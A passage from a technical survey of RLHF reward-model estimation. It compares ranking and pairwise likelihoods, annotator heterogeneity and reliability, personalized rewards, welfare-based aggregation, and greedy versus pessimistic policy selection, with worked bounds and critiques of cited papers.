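| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 94% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 88% |
| K, very large | K(K−1)/2 | about 2K | about 1.5K | 75% |

A ranking of nine responses thus gives about as much information as 12 independent comparisons even with the best method, although it contains 36 pairs. Ordinary logistic regression treats the 36 pairs as independent, so it understates the variance by a factor of (K+1)/3. For K = 9, the reported standard errors are about 1.8 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 72% of the time. For K = 4, the standard errors are 1.3 times too small.

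The sandwich covariance or the bootstrap corrects this if the developer groups the pairs by ranking, in the same way as labels by annotator.

When rankings differ in length and all responses have equal rewards, the best weight for a pair is proportional to 1/(K+1), where K is the number of responses in the ranking it came from. Suppose half the rankings contain four responses and half contain nine, with similar feature differences in both. Weighting all pairs equally keeps 94% of the information available with the best weights. Giving every ranking the same total weight keeps only 75%, because it loses most of the advantage of the longer rankings.

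### Do simulations agree?

Zhu and colleagues drew three-dimensional features and weights from a normal distribution and simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. The errors of both methods fell as the number of rankings grew. With more rankings, the full likelihood did better than splitting into pairs, and its advantage was greater for nine responses than for four.

The simulations by Han and Xu can be used to check the equal-reward formulas, because their true scores lie within 0.5 of zero, close to the equal-reward case. With 200 items and lists of three to six, the average standard error was 0.124 for the full likelihood and 0.131 for splitting. The full likelihood's variance was thus 10% lower, which matches the formulas for that mix of lengths. With lists of five, the standard errors were 0.146 and 0.153, so the variance was 9% lower, compared with 8% from the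 formulas. Both methods' 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, because Han and Xu used the correct variance for each. In a related simulation, splitting had the smaller maximum error in about one run in five.

They recommend splitting for uncertainty estimates partly because it takes less computing time. Their variance formula for the full likelihood averages over every possible order of a list, which took 48 seconds in the 200-item simulation, compared with 0.9 seconds for splitting. For a data set of 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 horses each, they considered the full calculation infeasible and used only the split fit. With linear features and a fixed d, this averaging is unnecessary, because the Hessian of the full likelihood at θ̂, computed from the observed rankings alone, estimates the same information matrix in large samples.

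### When people name only the best

Annotators could also pick only the best of K responses, but this loses most of the information in a full ranking. In the 200-item simulation, the standard error from winners alone was 0.220, so the variance was about three times that from full rankings.

Saha and Gopalan study how many rounds a learner needs to find a nearly best item among N when it can choose each set of K items using the earlier results. A nearly best item is one that beats the best with probability above 1/2 − ε. If the learner sees only the winner of each set, it needs on the order of N·log(1/δ)/ε² rounds, whatever K is. If it sees the top m items in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m, up to logarithmic factors. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018), the number of rounds needed to recover a nearly correct ranking of all N items depends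 on K and m in the same way.

These theorems concern separate items and adaptively chosen sets, but the equal-reward calculation shows a similar pattern for linear features. Choosing the best of K responses is worth 2(1 − 1/K) comparisons. This is never more than two because, although the winner of a larger set beats more rivals, any particular response wins less often. Each further choice from the remaining responses adds between one and two comparisons. Naming the best of nine is worth 1.8 comparisons, and ranking the best three is worth 5.2.

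### A guarantee that improves with the length of the list

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that longer rankings also lead to better policies. In their setting, each of T rounds starts with a randomly drawn prompt. The learner chooses two to K of the available responses and receives a Plackett–Luce ranking of them. After the last round, it outputs a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The error is this policy's suboptimality, measured in true reward without a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

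The M-AUPO algorithm begins each round with the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. It then adds responses one at a time as long as an average uncertainty score for the set does not fall. After each ranking, it updates the estimate with a gradient step instead of refitting to all the data, so the computation per round stays constant. One version uses the likelihood of the full ranking, and the other splits the ranking into pairs.

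If S_t is the set shown in round t, the suboptimality is at most of order

(d/T) √( Σ_t 1/|S_t| ),

up to logarithmic factors, polynomial factors in B and a further term that falls as 1/T. When every set has K responses, this is d/√(KT). The leading term also avoids the exponential dependence on B found in most earlier bounds. The proof achieves this by separately counting the rounds in which some reward difference is still very uncertain, and there are few enough of them that they affect only the 1/T term.

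The exponential is now in that second term, which is d²e^(6B)/T for the split version and K⁴ times larger for the full one. With d = K = 5, B = 1 and all hidden factors set to 1, the leading term dominates the split bound only after about 20 million rounds. The theorem therefore describes the limit of very large T, although the algorithm can do well with far fewer rounds.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/(K√T), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √K. The upper bound probably has the right power of K. A ranking is a function of K independent noisy scores, so it can't contain more information than they do. Information therefore grows at most in proportion to K, and the error should fall no faster than 1/√K. The split-fitting bound derived above also falls as 1/√K.

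In their synthetic experiment, with 5 features, 100 possible responses and 200 rounds, the suboptimality fell as the maximum list length rose from 2 to 10. With lists of five, the final suboptimality was 0.04 for the full version of M-AUPO and 0.02 for the split version, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 when the lists were random. Lee and colleagues attribute the full version's worse result to having to approximate an average over possible rankings when it selects responses, so the result does not contradict the efficiency calculation.

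They also ran the split version for 20,000 rounds on two public collections of questions with candidate answers, using 2,048 features from a frozen language model. Longer lists helped there too. For both collections, a published reward model served as the true reward and generated the rankings. The experiments are therefore evidence that the algorithm works with realistic features, but they don't test whether people rank as the ranking model assumes.

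### Choosing a format and a fit

Whether to ask for rankings depends on what takes the annotator's time. Sorting nine responses takes up to 19 mental comparisons even with an optimal method, and the ranking is only about as informative as 12 separate pairs. But the annotator reads only nine responses, instead of the 24 in those pairs. Ranking therefore takes less time when answers are long and easy to judge. Separate pairs may be a better use of the annotator's time when answers are short but need careful thought, such as two proofs that differ in one line, and they can also cover more prompts.

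These calculations assume that annotators give the ninth response as much attention as the first. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's longest lists exceed that. If annotators choose the top three with care and order the rest almost at random, the carelessly ordered pairs shrink the estimated reward differences towards zero. A developer who suspects this can use only the first three factors of the Plackett–Luce product or, when splitting rankings into pairs, drop every pair in which neither response reached the top three. Dropping these pairs causes no bias, because under Plackett–Luce whether a pair is kept is independent of which of its two responses ranked higher.

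AI labellers make full rankings easier to collect, because one query can return a whole ranking and the labeller does not tire. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), a vision-language model ranked three to five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. Policies trained with the full likelihood did about as well as those trained on rankings split into pairs. The efficiency figures of 96% to 92% for lists of this length would suggest such a small difference, although the paper's reward models were not linear.

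The order in which people make their choices may matter more than efficiency. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that they pick the best response first and work down. If they instead discard the worst response first and work up, with each choice following the same kind of rule, every pair still obeys the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so splitting remains consistent. But the rankings as a whole follow a different distribution, so the full likelihood is biased. When the rewards are nearly equal, it shrinks all reward differences by about 12% for lists of four and 21% for lists of nine, however many rankings are collected. If people do work from the top down, the full likelihood needs about an eighth fewer labels than splitting for lists of nine.

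Comparing the two fits can help show which case applies. If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, both fits estimate the same θ*, and in large samples the covariance of their difference is the split fit's covariance minus the full fit's. A difference much larger than this covariance implies is evidence against the model. Econometricians call this check a Hausman test. Until the rankings pass it, it is safer to split them into pairs and compute the standard errors from whole rankings.

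## Labels from many annotators who disagree

Every bound so far assumes that a single reward function generates all the labels. Suppose that half of the annotators see a reward difference of +3 between two answers and the other half see −1. The first group chooses the first answer 95% of the time and the second group chooses it 27% of the time, so it wins 61% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels converges to the log odds of 61%, which are 0.45, rather than to the average reward difference of 1, however many labels the developer collects.

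Pooling can also reverse the order of two answers. If the reward difference between the first and second answer is +3 for 30% of annotators and −1 for the other 70%, the average difference is +0.2, but the first answer wins only 47% of comparisons, so the pooled estimate converges to −0.10.

### What a single fit estimates

Pooling labels averages the annotators' choice probabilities, and the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Raising a reward difference from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points to the chance of winning, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds only 22. People with strong preferences therefore affect the pooled estimate less than they affect the average reward.

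The average of several logistic curves is not a logistic curve. For example, suppose two answers differ by t units of a single feature, and half of the annotators give that feature a weight of 3 while the other half give it a weight of −1.

| Difference t | First answer's share of wins | Log odds | Weight implied by this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
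| 2 | 55.8% | 0.23 | 0.12 |

No single weight fits all three rows. The pooled weight will be close to the true average of 1 if most pairs contain similar answers, and close to 0 if most contain very different ones. The choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimate when annotators share one reward, but when their rewards differ, it also affects the value the estimate converges to. More labels only narrow the error bars around that value.

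*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the pooled fit when every response to a prompt has its own free score. Setting the gradient of the expected loss to zero makes each response's predicted win rate against a random candidate equal its actual win rate. The fitted scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, as the Borda count voting rule does.

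Under this rule, the order of two responses can depend on a third. In the 30/70 example, response B is slightly ahead of response A. Suppose we add a response C that the 30% rate midway between A and B, and that the 70% rate 5 below A and 6 below B. A beats C 94% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 71% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the fit now puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases among the candidates can change the scores.

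Some developers take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Voting also discards the size of each majority. With enough voters, an answer with 53% support is labeled the winner every time, so the labels become separable and the estimated reward difference grows without limit.

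### What repeated labels from one person are worth

If each annotator gives only one label, a developer who looks at a single pair cannot distinguish the half-and-half disagreement from a shared reward difference of 0.45. The developer can distinguish them by having each annotator judge two equivalent pairs. An annotator's two labels match 76% of the time under the half-and-half disagreement and 52% of the time if all annotators share one reward.

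The same correlation reduces the amount of information in the data. If each annotator gives m labels and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall win share is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent labels. In the half-and-half example, ρ is 0.49. With 1,000 annotators and 50 labels each, the factor is 25, so the 50,000 labels give the same precision as about 2,000 independent ones, or two per annotator. With milder disagreement, where half of the annotators see a difference of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the 50,000 labels are equivalent to about 15,100 independent ones.

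These figures assume that all the pairs are alike, and the correlation is usually smaller when each person judges varied pairs. But if the aim is to learn about a population, hiring more annotators helps more than asking the same ones for more labels. With 40 annotators, roughly the number InstructGPT used, the share who see +3 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, however many pairs each one labelled. A sandwich covariance grouped by annotator accounts for this uncertainty. The uncertainty disappears if the developer only wants the average reward of the people who gave the labels, because the choice of whom to hire then adds no error.

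### One reward, different reliability

The mildest form of disagreement is that everyone shares a reward but some people judge more carefully. Annotator j then prefers the first response with probability

σ(a_j ⟨θ*, z⟩),

where a_j is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with a_j = 0 flips a coin, and one with a negative a_j tends to pick the worse response. The labels determine only the products a_jθ*, because doubling every reliability and halving θ* changes nothing. One constraint, such as an average reliability of 1, fixes the scale.

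Ignoring differences in reliability distorts the reward even when every a_j is positive. The earlier weights were 2 for correctness and −0.5 for length. If half of the annotators have reliability 0.2 and half have 1.8, and each pair differs by one unit of one feature, the pooled weights converge to 1.30 and −0.48. Both signs are right, but a unit of correctness offsets 2.7 units of length instead of 4.

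If the reliabilities a_j are known, the fit is still a logistic regression, with a_jz as the covariate, and the single-annotator bound applies to those covariates. If they are unknown and the pairs are evenly matched, the expected squared error in an annotator's reward differences is roughly 4d/n + 4/m. The first term comes from estimating θ* and falls with the total number of labels n. The second comes from estimating a_j and falls only with that annotator's own m labels. With d = 100 features and 1,000 annotators who each give 50 labels, the terms are 0.008 and 0.08, so estimating a_j adds ten times as much error as estimating θ*.

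Liu, Lu and Sun avoid the personal part by predicting reliability from an annotator's traits t, such as age or education:

a(t) = ψ₀(t) + ⟨γ, ψ(t)⟩,

where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions and everyone shares the weights γ. They prove that the summed squared errors in θ and γ fall as 1/n, plus an optimization error that shrinks geometrically with each step of the algorithm. The loss is convex in θ and in γ separately but not jointly, so the algorithm alternates between them, and the theorem requires it to start close to the truth. The theorem also holds the numbers of features and traits fixed, so their effect is hidden in its constants.

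The paper's condition for identifying both θ and γ, that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere, is not quite enough. If ψ₀ is also one of the entries of ψ, scaling θ down and adjusting γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A later assumption rules this case out by requiring the information about θ to stay positive definite after allowing for γ.

Estimating γ always reduces the information about θ, but when rewards are nearly equal and traits are unrelated to the pairs, the loss is in only one direction. Calculation shows that the covariance of θ̂ then increases by a multiple of θ*θ*ᵀ, so the extra variance in a reward difference is proportional to the square of that difference. This affects the scale of the rewards far more than the order of two similar answers.

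The overall uncertainty can still be large. In Liu, Lu and Sun's simulations, the 95% intervals for the weights had an average length of 2.5 with 200 comparisons and 1.3 with 600. The true weights were all between 0.25 and 0.5, so most of these intervals must have included zero.

### Asking the right annotator about the right pair

Reliability also affects which annotator a developer should ask. A label from an annotator with reliability a contributes Fisher information

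a² σ′(a⟨θ*, z⟩) z zᵀ.

For a given pair, a label gives the most information about the reward difference when the annotator would pick the better response about 92% of the time. If the difference is 3, an annotator with reliability 2 almost always picks the better response, so their labels reveal the order but little about the size of the difference. An annotator with reliability 0.8 provides about five times as much information. If the difference is 0.5, the annotator with reliability 2 provides about five times as much as the other.

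Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative and design an algorithm that accounts for this. In their model, each annotator has a separate reliability for each topic, so a lawyer can be reliable on law but unreliable on music. At each step, the algorithm evaluates every combination of available pair and annotator and selects the one that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix, which is the D-optimal design criterion. It then collects the label and refits θ.

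When the annotators' reliabilities are known and T is much larger than d, the error after T labels is at most of order √((d log(T/d) + log(1/δ))/T), measured in the norm given by the estimated information matrix. This bound has the same form as the single-annotator bound, apart from a logarithm. In large samples, the estimate is as precise as it would be under the best design chosen with full knowledge of θ*.

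The simulation used to test the algorithm had five features, 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 labels, with reliabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

| What the algorithm chose | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 |

Choosing the pairs helped more than choosing the annotators, and choosing both was best. However, the true parameter has a norm of only 1.12, so guessing zero for every weight would have given a smaller error than any of these methods. The simulation is therefore evidence of how the methods compare when 1,000 labels are too few for an accurate estimate.

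Liu, Shi and Sun also used the PRISM data, with 14 groups of annotators, 22 topics, 3,072 features and a budget of 5,000 labels. On an easy set of held-out answer pairs from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the fitted reward ranked the better answer higher 91% of the time, against 79% with random selection. On code in six programming languages, its accuracy was 56% to 63%, against 53% to 58% with random selection. When the rewards were used to choose among several existing answers to each PRISM question, the average human score of the chosen answer rose from 68.7 to 69.7.

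These tests treat 308 estimated reliabilities, one for each group and topic, as exact. To fix the scale, Liu, Shi and Sun set every group's reliability on the first topic to 1. Setting one group's reliability would have been enough, and setting the other 13 to the same value amounts to assuming that all groups judge that topic equally well. In a further simulation, the algorithm remained stable when they added random positive errors to the reliabilities, but they did not test underestimates.

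Selecting annotators this way is risky if people have different rewards. In a model with one shared reward, an annotator whose reward differs looks unreliable, and labels from an annotator with an estimated reliability near zero add almost no information. The algorithm would then stop selecting the people whose preferences the current estimate represents worst.

### Separate rewards, and what annotators can share

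Giving each annotator a separate reward removes the bias of pooling, but few people provide enough labels to fit one. A model can instead let annotators share part of the reward. The table compares several ways of doing this for 1,000 annotators, 50 labels per annotator and 100 features. Each entry is the expected squared error in one annotator's reward differences, calculated as four times the number of free parameters divided by the number of labels used to estimate them. This formula holds for large samples and evenly matched pairs, and it leaves out any bias from choosing the wrong model.

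| Model | Log odds of annotator j's choice | Shared part of error | Personal part of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | ⟨θ, z⟩ | 0.008 | none |
| One reward, personal reliability | a_j⟨θ, z⟩ | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Five known groups, with j in group g | ⟨θ_g, z⟩ | 0.04 | none |
| Personal weights on five shared directions | ⟨Uα_j, z⟩ | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 38 traits, interaction of rank 3 | t_jᵀΘz | 0.03 | none |
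| A separate reward for each annotator | ⟨θ_j, z⟩ | none | 8 |

The last figure is optimistic, because 50 labels on 100 features normally separate.

Adding annotators reduces only the shared part of the error. With five shared directions, doubling the number of annotators lowers the total error from 0.44 to 0.42, while doubling the labels per annotator halves the total error. Reducing the personal part to 0.04 would take 500 labels from each person. A personal reward is therefore worth fitting only if annotators' reward differences typically deviate from the average by more than about 0.65, whose square is 0.42. Below that, the single reward predicts an individual's preferences better, apart from the bias of pooling. In the half-and-half example, they deviate by 2.

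**Groups.** If the developer knows who belongs to which group, they can fit a separate logistic regression to each group's labels. Otherwise, they have to infer each person's group from repeated labels by that person. When the two groups' reward differences are known and as far apart as +3 and −1, ten labels per person are enough to keep the chance of assigning someone to the wrong group below about 1.3%. More labels are needed when the reward differences are closer together.

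*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an algorithm that learns the groups and their rewards together. Its bound contains a variance term that grows with the number of groups and a bias term that shrinks as the groups become more uniform. The guarantee is weak because the loss in policy value falls only as the fourth root of the number of labels per annotator. With five groups, ten learned features and 50 labels per annotator, the variance term is above 1 before constants. It also doesn't improve when more people join a group, although pooling their labels should help. The bound is probably loose, so it is not a good guide to choosing the number of groups.

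**Shared directions.** Here each person's reward parameter is θ_j = Uα_j, where the d × q matrix U holds q directions that everyone shares and α_j holds the q personal weights. The labels can determine θ_j but not U and α_j separately, because rotating U and adjusting α_j gives the same rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study J parties with m labels each, where a party is a person or a stakeholder group. With high probability, every party's squared error in its own data-covariance norm is at most of order

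q²/m + d q² log d/(Jm) + log(J/δ)/m.

The q²/m term is the error from estimating each party's own weights, and the term with Jm in the denominator is the error from estimating the directions all parties share. The last term is there because the bound holds for all parties at once. For five directions and the numbers in the table, the first two terms are 0.5 and 0.23 before constants, but the theorem does not cover that case because it requires m to be much larger than d. It therefore suits a few large parties better than a thousand individuals with 50 labels each. The parties' weights must also spread over all q directions, since nobody can learn a direction of taste that hardly varies among the annotators.

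Park and colleagues prove a similar bound for features that a network learns from the labels. The squared bound has two terms. The first, (q + log(J/δ))/m, comes from estimating each annotator's personal weights. The second is q·log N/(Jm), where N counts the candidate rewards for all annotators together. For linear features, log N is of order dq + Jq, up to a logarithm. The Jq part comes from the personal weights and contributes a term of order q²/m, which more annotators cannot reduce even though they increase the total number of labels, Jm. Both papers prove lower bounds of order √(q/m) on the loss in policy value, so their upper bounds may be too large by a factor of √q.

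Once the shared directions are known, adding a new user requires fitting only that user's q personal weights. Park and colleagues do this by freezing the learned features, and their bound for the new user has the same form as for the original annotators. With five directions, the user's 50 labels have to determine five numbers instead of 100.

Zhong and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, 24 features and three shared directions. Half of the parties supplied between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half supplied twice as many. Separate fits improved with more data but did worse than the joint fit at every sample size. The pooled fit also had a substantial gap at every sample size, even when each party was given equal total weight, so the unequal numbers of labels were not the main cause.

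*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) analyzes the low-rank personalized reward mentioned earlier, tᵀΘφ(x,y), where t lists the annotator's traits and Θ has rank q. Several of the other models are special cases. A single constant trait gives one shared reward, an indicator for each party gives each party its own reward, and a rank-1 Θ gives one shared reward with annotator reliability that depends on traits.

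Low rank lowers their bound on the loss in policy value from order √(d_t d/n) to order √((d_t + d)q/n), where d_t is the number of traits. With 38 traits, 100 features, rank 3 and 50,000 labels, these are 0.28 and 0.09 before constants. Their bound on the error in Θ itself is weaker than it looks. The dimensions appear explicitly only in a logarithm, but the constant in front must depend on how well the data cover every combination of a trait and a feature. If the trait and feature vectors have norm at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding covariance is at most 4/(d_t d), or about 0.001 here. The algorithm also needs a starting point near the true Θ. They suggest fitting without the rank constraint to find one, but this takes many of the labels that the low-rank model was supposed to save.

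The trait model has no personal error because it assumes that two people with the same traits have the same reward. If they don't, the model still pools their labels and has the same bias as any pooled fit. The model can also adjust for a change of population. If college students provide the labels but young children will use the system, replacing t with the children's average traits gives their average reward. This is an extrapolation if the data contain few labels from children.

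### Which reward to aim for

Even with a better model of the annotators, we still have to choose whose reward the language model should maximize. In the 30/70 example, answer A has a higher average reward than B by 0.2, but 70% of people prefer B. If the system can tell the two groups of users apart, it can give each group the answer it prefers, which raises the average reward by 0.9 compared with always giving B.

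A personal target makes sense when different people can be given different answers. In Lee, Sun and Liu's example, a scientist who asks what a star is may want to read about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may want to read about a glowing ball in the sky. A group target needs fewer labels per person and suits communities with stable shared preferences. When the same behavior applies to everyone, such as a rule on what to refuse, the developer has to combine the rewards. Averaging them accounts for how strongly each side feels, and maximizing the reward of the worst-off party protects minorities from a large loss.

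Zhong and colleagues describe three options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to one group of people, and 0, 0.5 and 1 to another group of equal size. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so a pooled reward cannot identify the middle option as a compromise. Recording which group each comparison came from is not enough, because all three options also have the same average reward. The middle option wins only under a rule that penalizes inequality, such as maximizing the reward of the worse-off group or maximizing Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the groups' rewards.

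Zhong and colleagues prove suboptimality bounds of the same order for the average, Nash and worst-off rules, so the choice among them has to depend on something else, such as how much each rule assumes beyond what comparisons can reveal. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's reward, but the worst-off rule depends on it. In the 30/70 example, if B is worth 0 to everyone, A is worth −1 to the majority, so the rule picks B. If A is worth 0 to everyone, B is worth −3 to the minority, so the rule picks A.

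Nash welfare has a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to make them positive, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Suppose one answer has reward 3 for one party and −3 for the other, and a second answer has reward −0.5 for both. Nash welfare is higher for the second answer if the constant is 4, but higher for the first if it is 10.

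The average does not depend on the zero points, but like the other rules it depends on the scale. A reward difference of 3 means only that a person chooses one answer 95% of the time. That person may care a great deal, or may have a mild preference and apply it consistently. Averaging fitted rewards therefore gives more weight to consistent people, and removing this effect requires separately assuming or measuring how much each person cares.

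People may also misreport their preferences if they know how their reports will be combined. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators state probabilities instead of choosing, and the rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. All but one of the annotators give the first answer 20%, and the last one gives it 60%. If everyone reports honestly, the combined probability is 33%. If the last annotator reports 87% instead, it rises to the 60% that annotator wanted, however many others there are. Park and colleagues show that charging people for the effect of their reports on others removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a labelling project would need a way to impose such charges.

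## Choosing a policy from the estimated reward: greedy or pessimistic

Suppose a developer wants the highest true reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The greedy policy answers each prompt with the response whose estimated reward is highest. It can fail no matter how many comparisons people make, because it favors responses whose estimated reward is too high. A pessimistic policy instead maximizes a lower confidence bound on its value. This prevents the failure, but only relative to a reference that the developer has to choose well.

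Let φ_π be the average feature vector of a policy π over the prompts, so that its value is ⟨θ*, φ_π⟩. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the greedy one, the suboptimality of π̂ is

⟨θ* − θ̂, φ_π*⟩ + ⟨θ̂, φ_π* − φ_π̂⟩ + ⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ_π̂⟩.

The middle term is never positive, because π̂ maximizes the estimated value. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which θ̂ underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Subtracting a reference vector φ_ref from both averages leaves this sum unchanged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the loss by

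‖Δ‖_A · ( ‖φ_π* − φ_ref‖_{A⁻¹} + ‖φ_π̂ − φ_ref‖_{A⁻¹} ).

The data may well cover the best policy, for example if skilled people wrote many of the compared responses. Ensuring that they cover the greedy policy is harder, because which policy is greedy depends partly on errors in the labels.

### One label can mislead the greedy policy

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt, four responses and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

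| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The third feature is always 0, and its weight is included only so that the weights sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between y₁ and y₂, and these give information about the second weight alone. The remaining comparison, between y₂ and y₃, gives the only information about the first weight.

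The worse response, y₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. If it does, increasing θ₁ always improves the fit, so the estimate θ̂₁ is positive and only the limit on the norm of θ keeps it finite. The estimated reward of y₁, θ̂₁ + θ̂₂, is then higher than that of y₄, θ̂₂, and the estimated reward of y₂ is higher than that of y₃. The greedy policy therefore picks y₁ or y₂, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 1.1 lower than that of y₄.

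The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. The proof gets a lower bound of 0.13 by multiplying 0.26, a lower bound on the chance of the wrong label, by 0.5 and by the loss of 1. The factor 0.5 is a lower bound on the chance that y₂ wins more than 45% of its comparisons with y₁, and this step needs a large n.

That step is unnecessary, because a positive θ̂₁ leads to the wrong choice whatever θ̂₂ is. The only complication is that the weights must sum to zero, which can force θ̂₁ below zero if y₁ wins nearly all its comparisons with y₂. Direct calculation with the limit B = 2 shows that the chance of this is never more than about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

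With 500 comparisons, the wrong label makes the error in the first weight about 2.4, but this contributes only 0.11 to the data-covariance norm. As the number of comparisons grows, the contribution shrinks to zero while the policy's loss stays the same.

### Maximizing a lower bound

The pessimistic algorithm starts from the confidence set of all θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_A ≤ R, where R is the bound on the norm error. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains θ*. The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest value over the set, measured relative to φ_ref:

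Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ_π − φ_ref⟩ − R · ‖φ_π − φ_ref‖_{A⁻¹}.

It then returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. To bound the loss, write J(π) = ⟨θ*, φ_π − φ_ref⟩ for the true value on the same scale, and split the suboptimality into

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most 0 because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. If θ* is in the confidence set, the last bracket is also at most 0, since the lowest value over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*. This leaves the first bracket, which equals ⟨θ* − θ̂, φ_π* − φ_ref⟩ plus the penalty. Each of these is at most R times the coverage of the best policy, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

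suboptimality ≤ 2R · ‖φ_π* − φ_ref‖_{A⁻¹}.

The bound no longer depends on how well the data cover π̂. A poorly covered policy can still have a high estimated value, but its penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, so the true value of π̂ is at least its penalized score. π̂ can therefore be worse than π* only if the penalized score underrates π*. The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*, so π̂ does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well, or better, even if the data cover π* poorly.

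*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as relaxing all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage. When people compare whole rankings, the same proof applies with the corresponding R.

### The reference policy decides what is safe

If φ_ref is the average feature vector of some reference policy, that policy's score is 0. The learned policy's score is then at least 0, so with probability at least 1 − δ its true value is no lower than the reference policy's. This guarantee is more useful when the reference policy is better.

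In the four-response example, Zhu and colleagues set φ_ref = 0, the feature vector of y₃. The coverage of y₄ is then √(n/(n − 1)), or almost 1. (They print n/(n − 1), which is its square.) The coverage of y₂ is √n. With δ = 5%, the explicit bound derived earlier gives R of about 1,220/√n, so the penalty on y₂ is about 1,220 however large n is. This is far more than any estimated reward, so the policy picks y₃ or y₄.

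Using y₂ as the reference reverses the result. The pessimistic policy then chooses y₁ or y₂, because only the single label connects them to the other two responses. It loses at least 1 every time, while the greedy policy does so only about 27% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Here that selects y₂, which appears in all n comparisons. A safer reference is a policy whose responses are known to be acceptable.

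Minimizing worst-case regret requires no reference, because regret compares two policies under the same θ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an example in which minimizing worst-case regret and maximizing worst-case return choose different policies. In the four-response example, when n is very large, y₁ and y₄ have similar worst-case regret because one label does not determine the sign of θ₁. Choosing each with probability 1/2 roughly halves that regret.

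Zhu and colleagues also simulated their example, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As n grew, the MLE's error in the data-covariance norm fell, but the greedy policy remained poor. They report that the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. This cannot have happened with the explicit R, which is still about 55 at n = 500, because the policy would have picked y₃ at every sample size and lost exactly 0.1. The simulation therefore supports pessimism with a much smaller penalty than the explicit bound gives.

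### A matching lower bound

For fixed γ, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order Λ√(d/n) on every problem in which the best policy's coverage is at most Λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case over these problems.

The construction has S = d/3 equally likely prompts, each with three responses and its own features. Response 3 is a baseline with features 0. People often compare response 2 with the baseline, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of each prompt's comparisons are between response 1 and the baseline. The reward of response 1 is either ε above or ε below that of response 2, independently for each prompt, which gives 2^S possible parameters. The learner has to determine from the labels whether response 1 or response 2 is better for each prompt.

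Only the n/S · 2/Λ² comparisons that include response 1 help with this. Changing its reward by 2ε changes the distribution of each such label by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most (2ε)²/8, so the total for a prompt is at most nε²/(SΛ²). With ε = Λ√(S/n), this total is at most 1, and every method's error probability, averaged over the two cases, is at least e⁻¹/4, or about 0.09. Each error causes a loss of at least ε, so by Assouad's lemma, which combines these separate two-way tests, the worst-case expected loss is at least 0.09ε, or about 0.05Λ√(d/n).

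The parameters in this construction fit in a ball of fixed radius only if n is at least of order d²Λ², so the printed theorem's condition that n be of order dΛ² is not enough. As with the bounds on the reward error, only the upper bound contains 1/γ.

### When greedy is good enough

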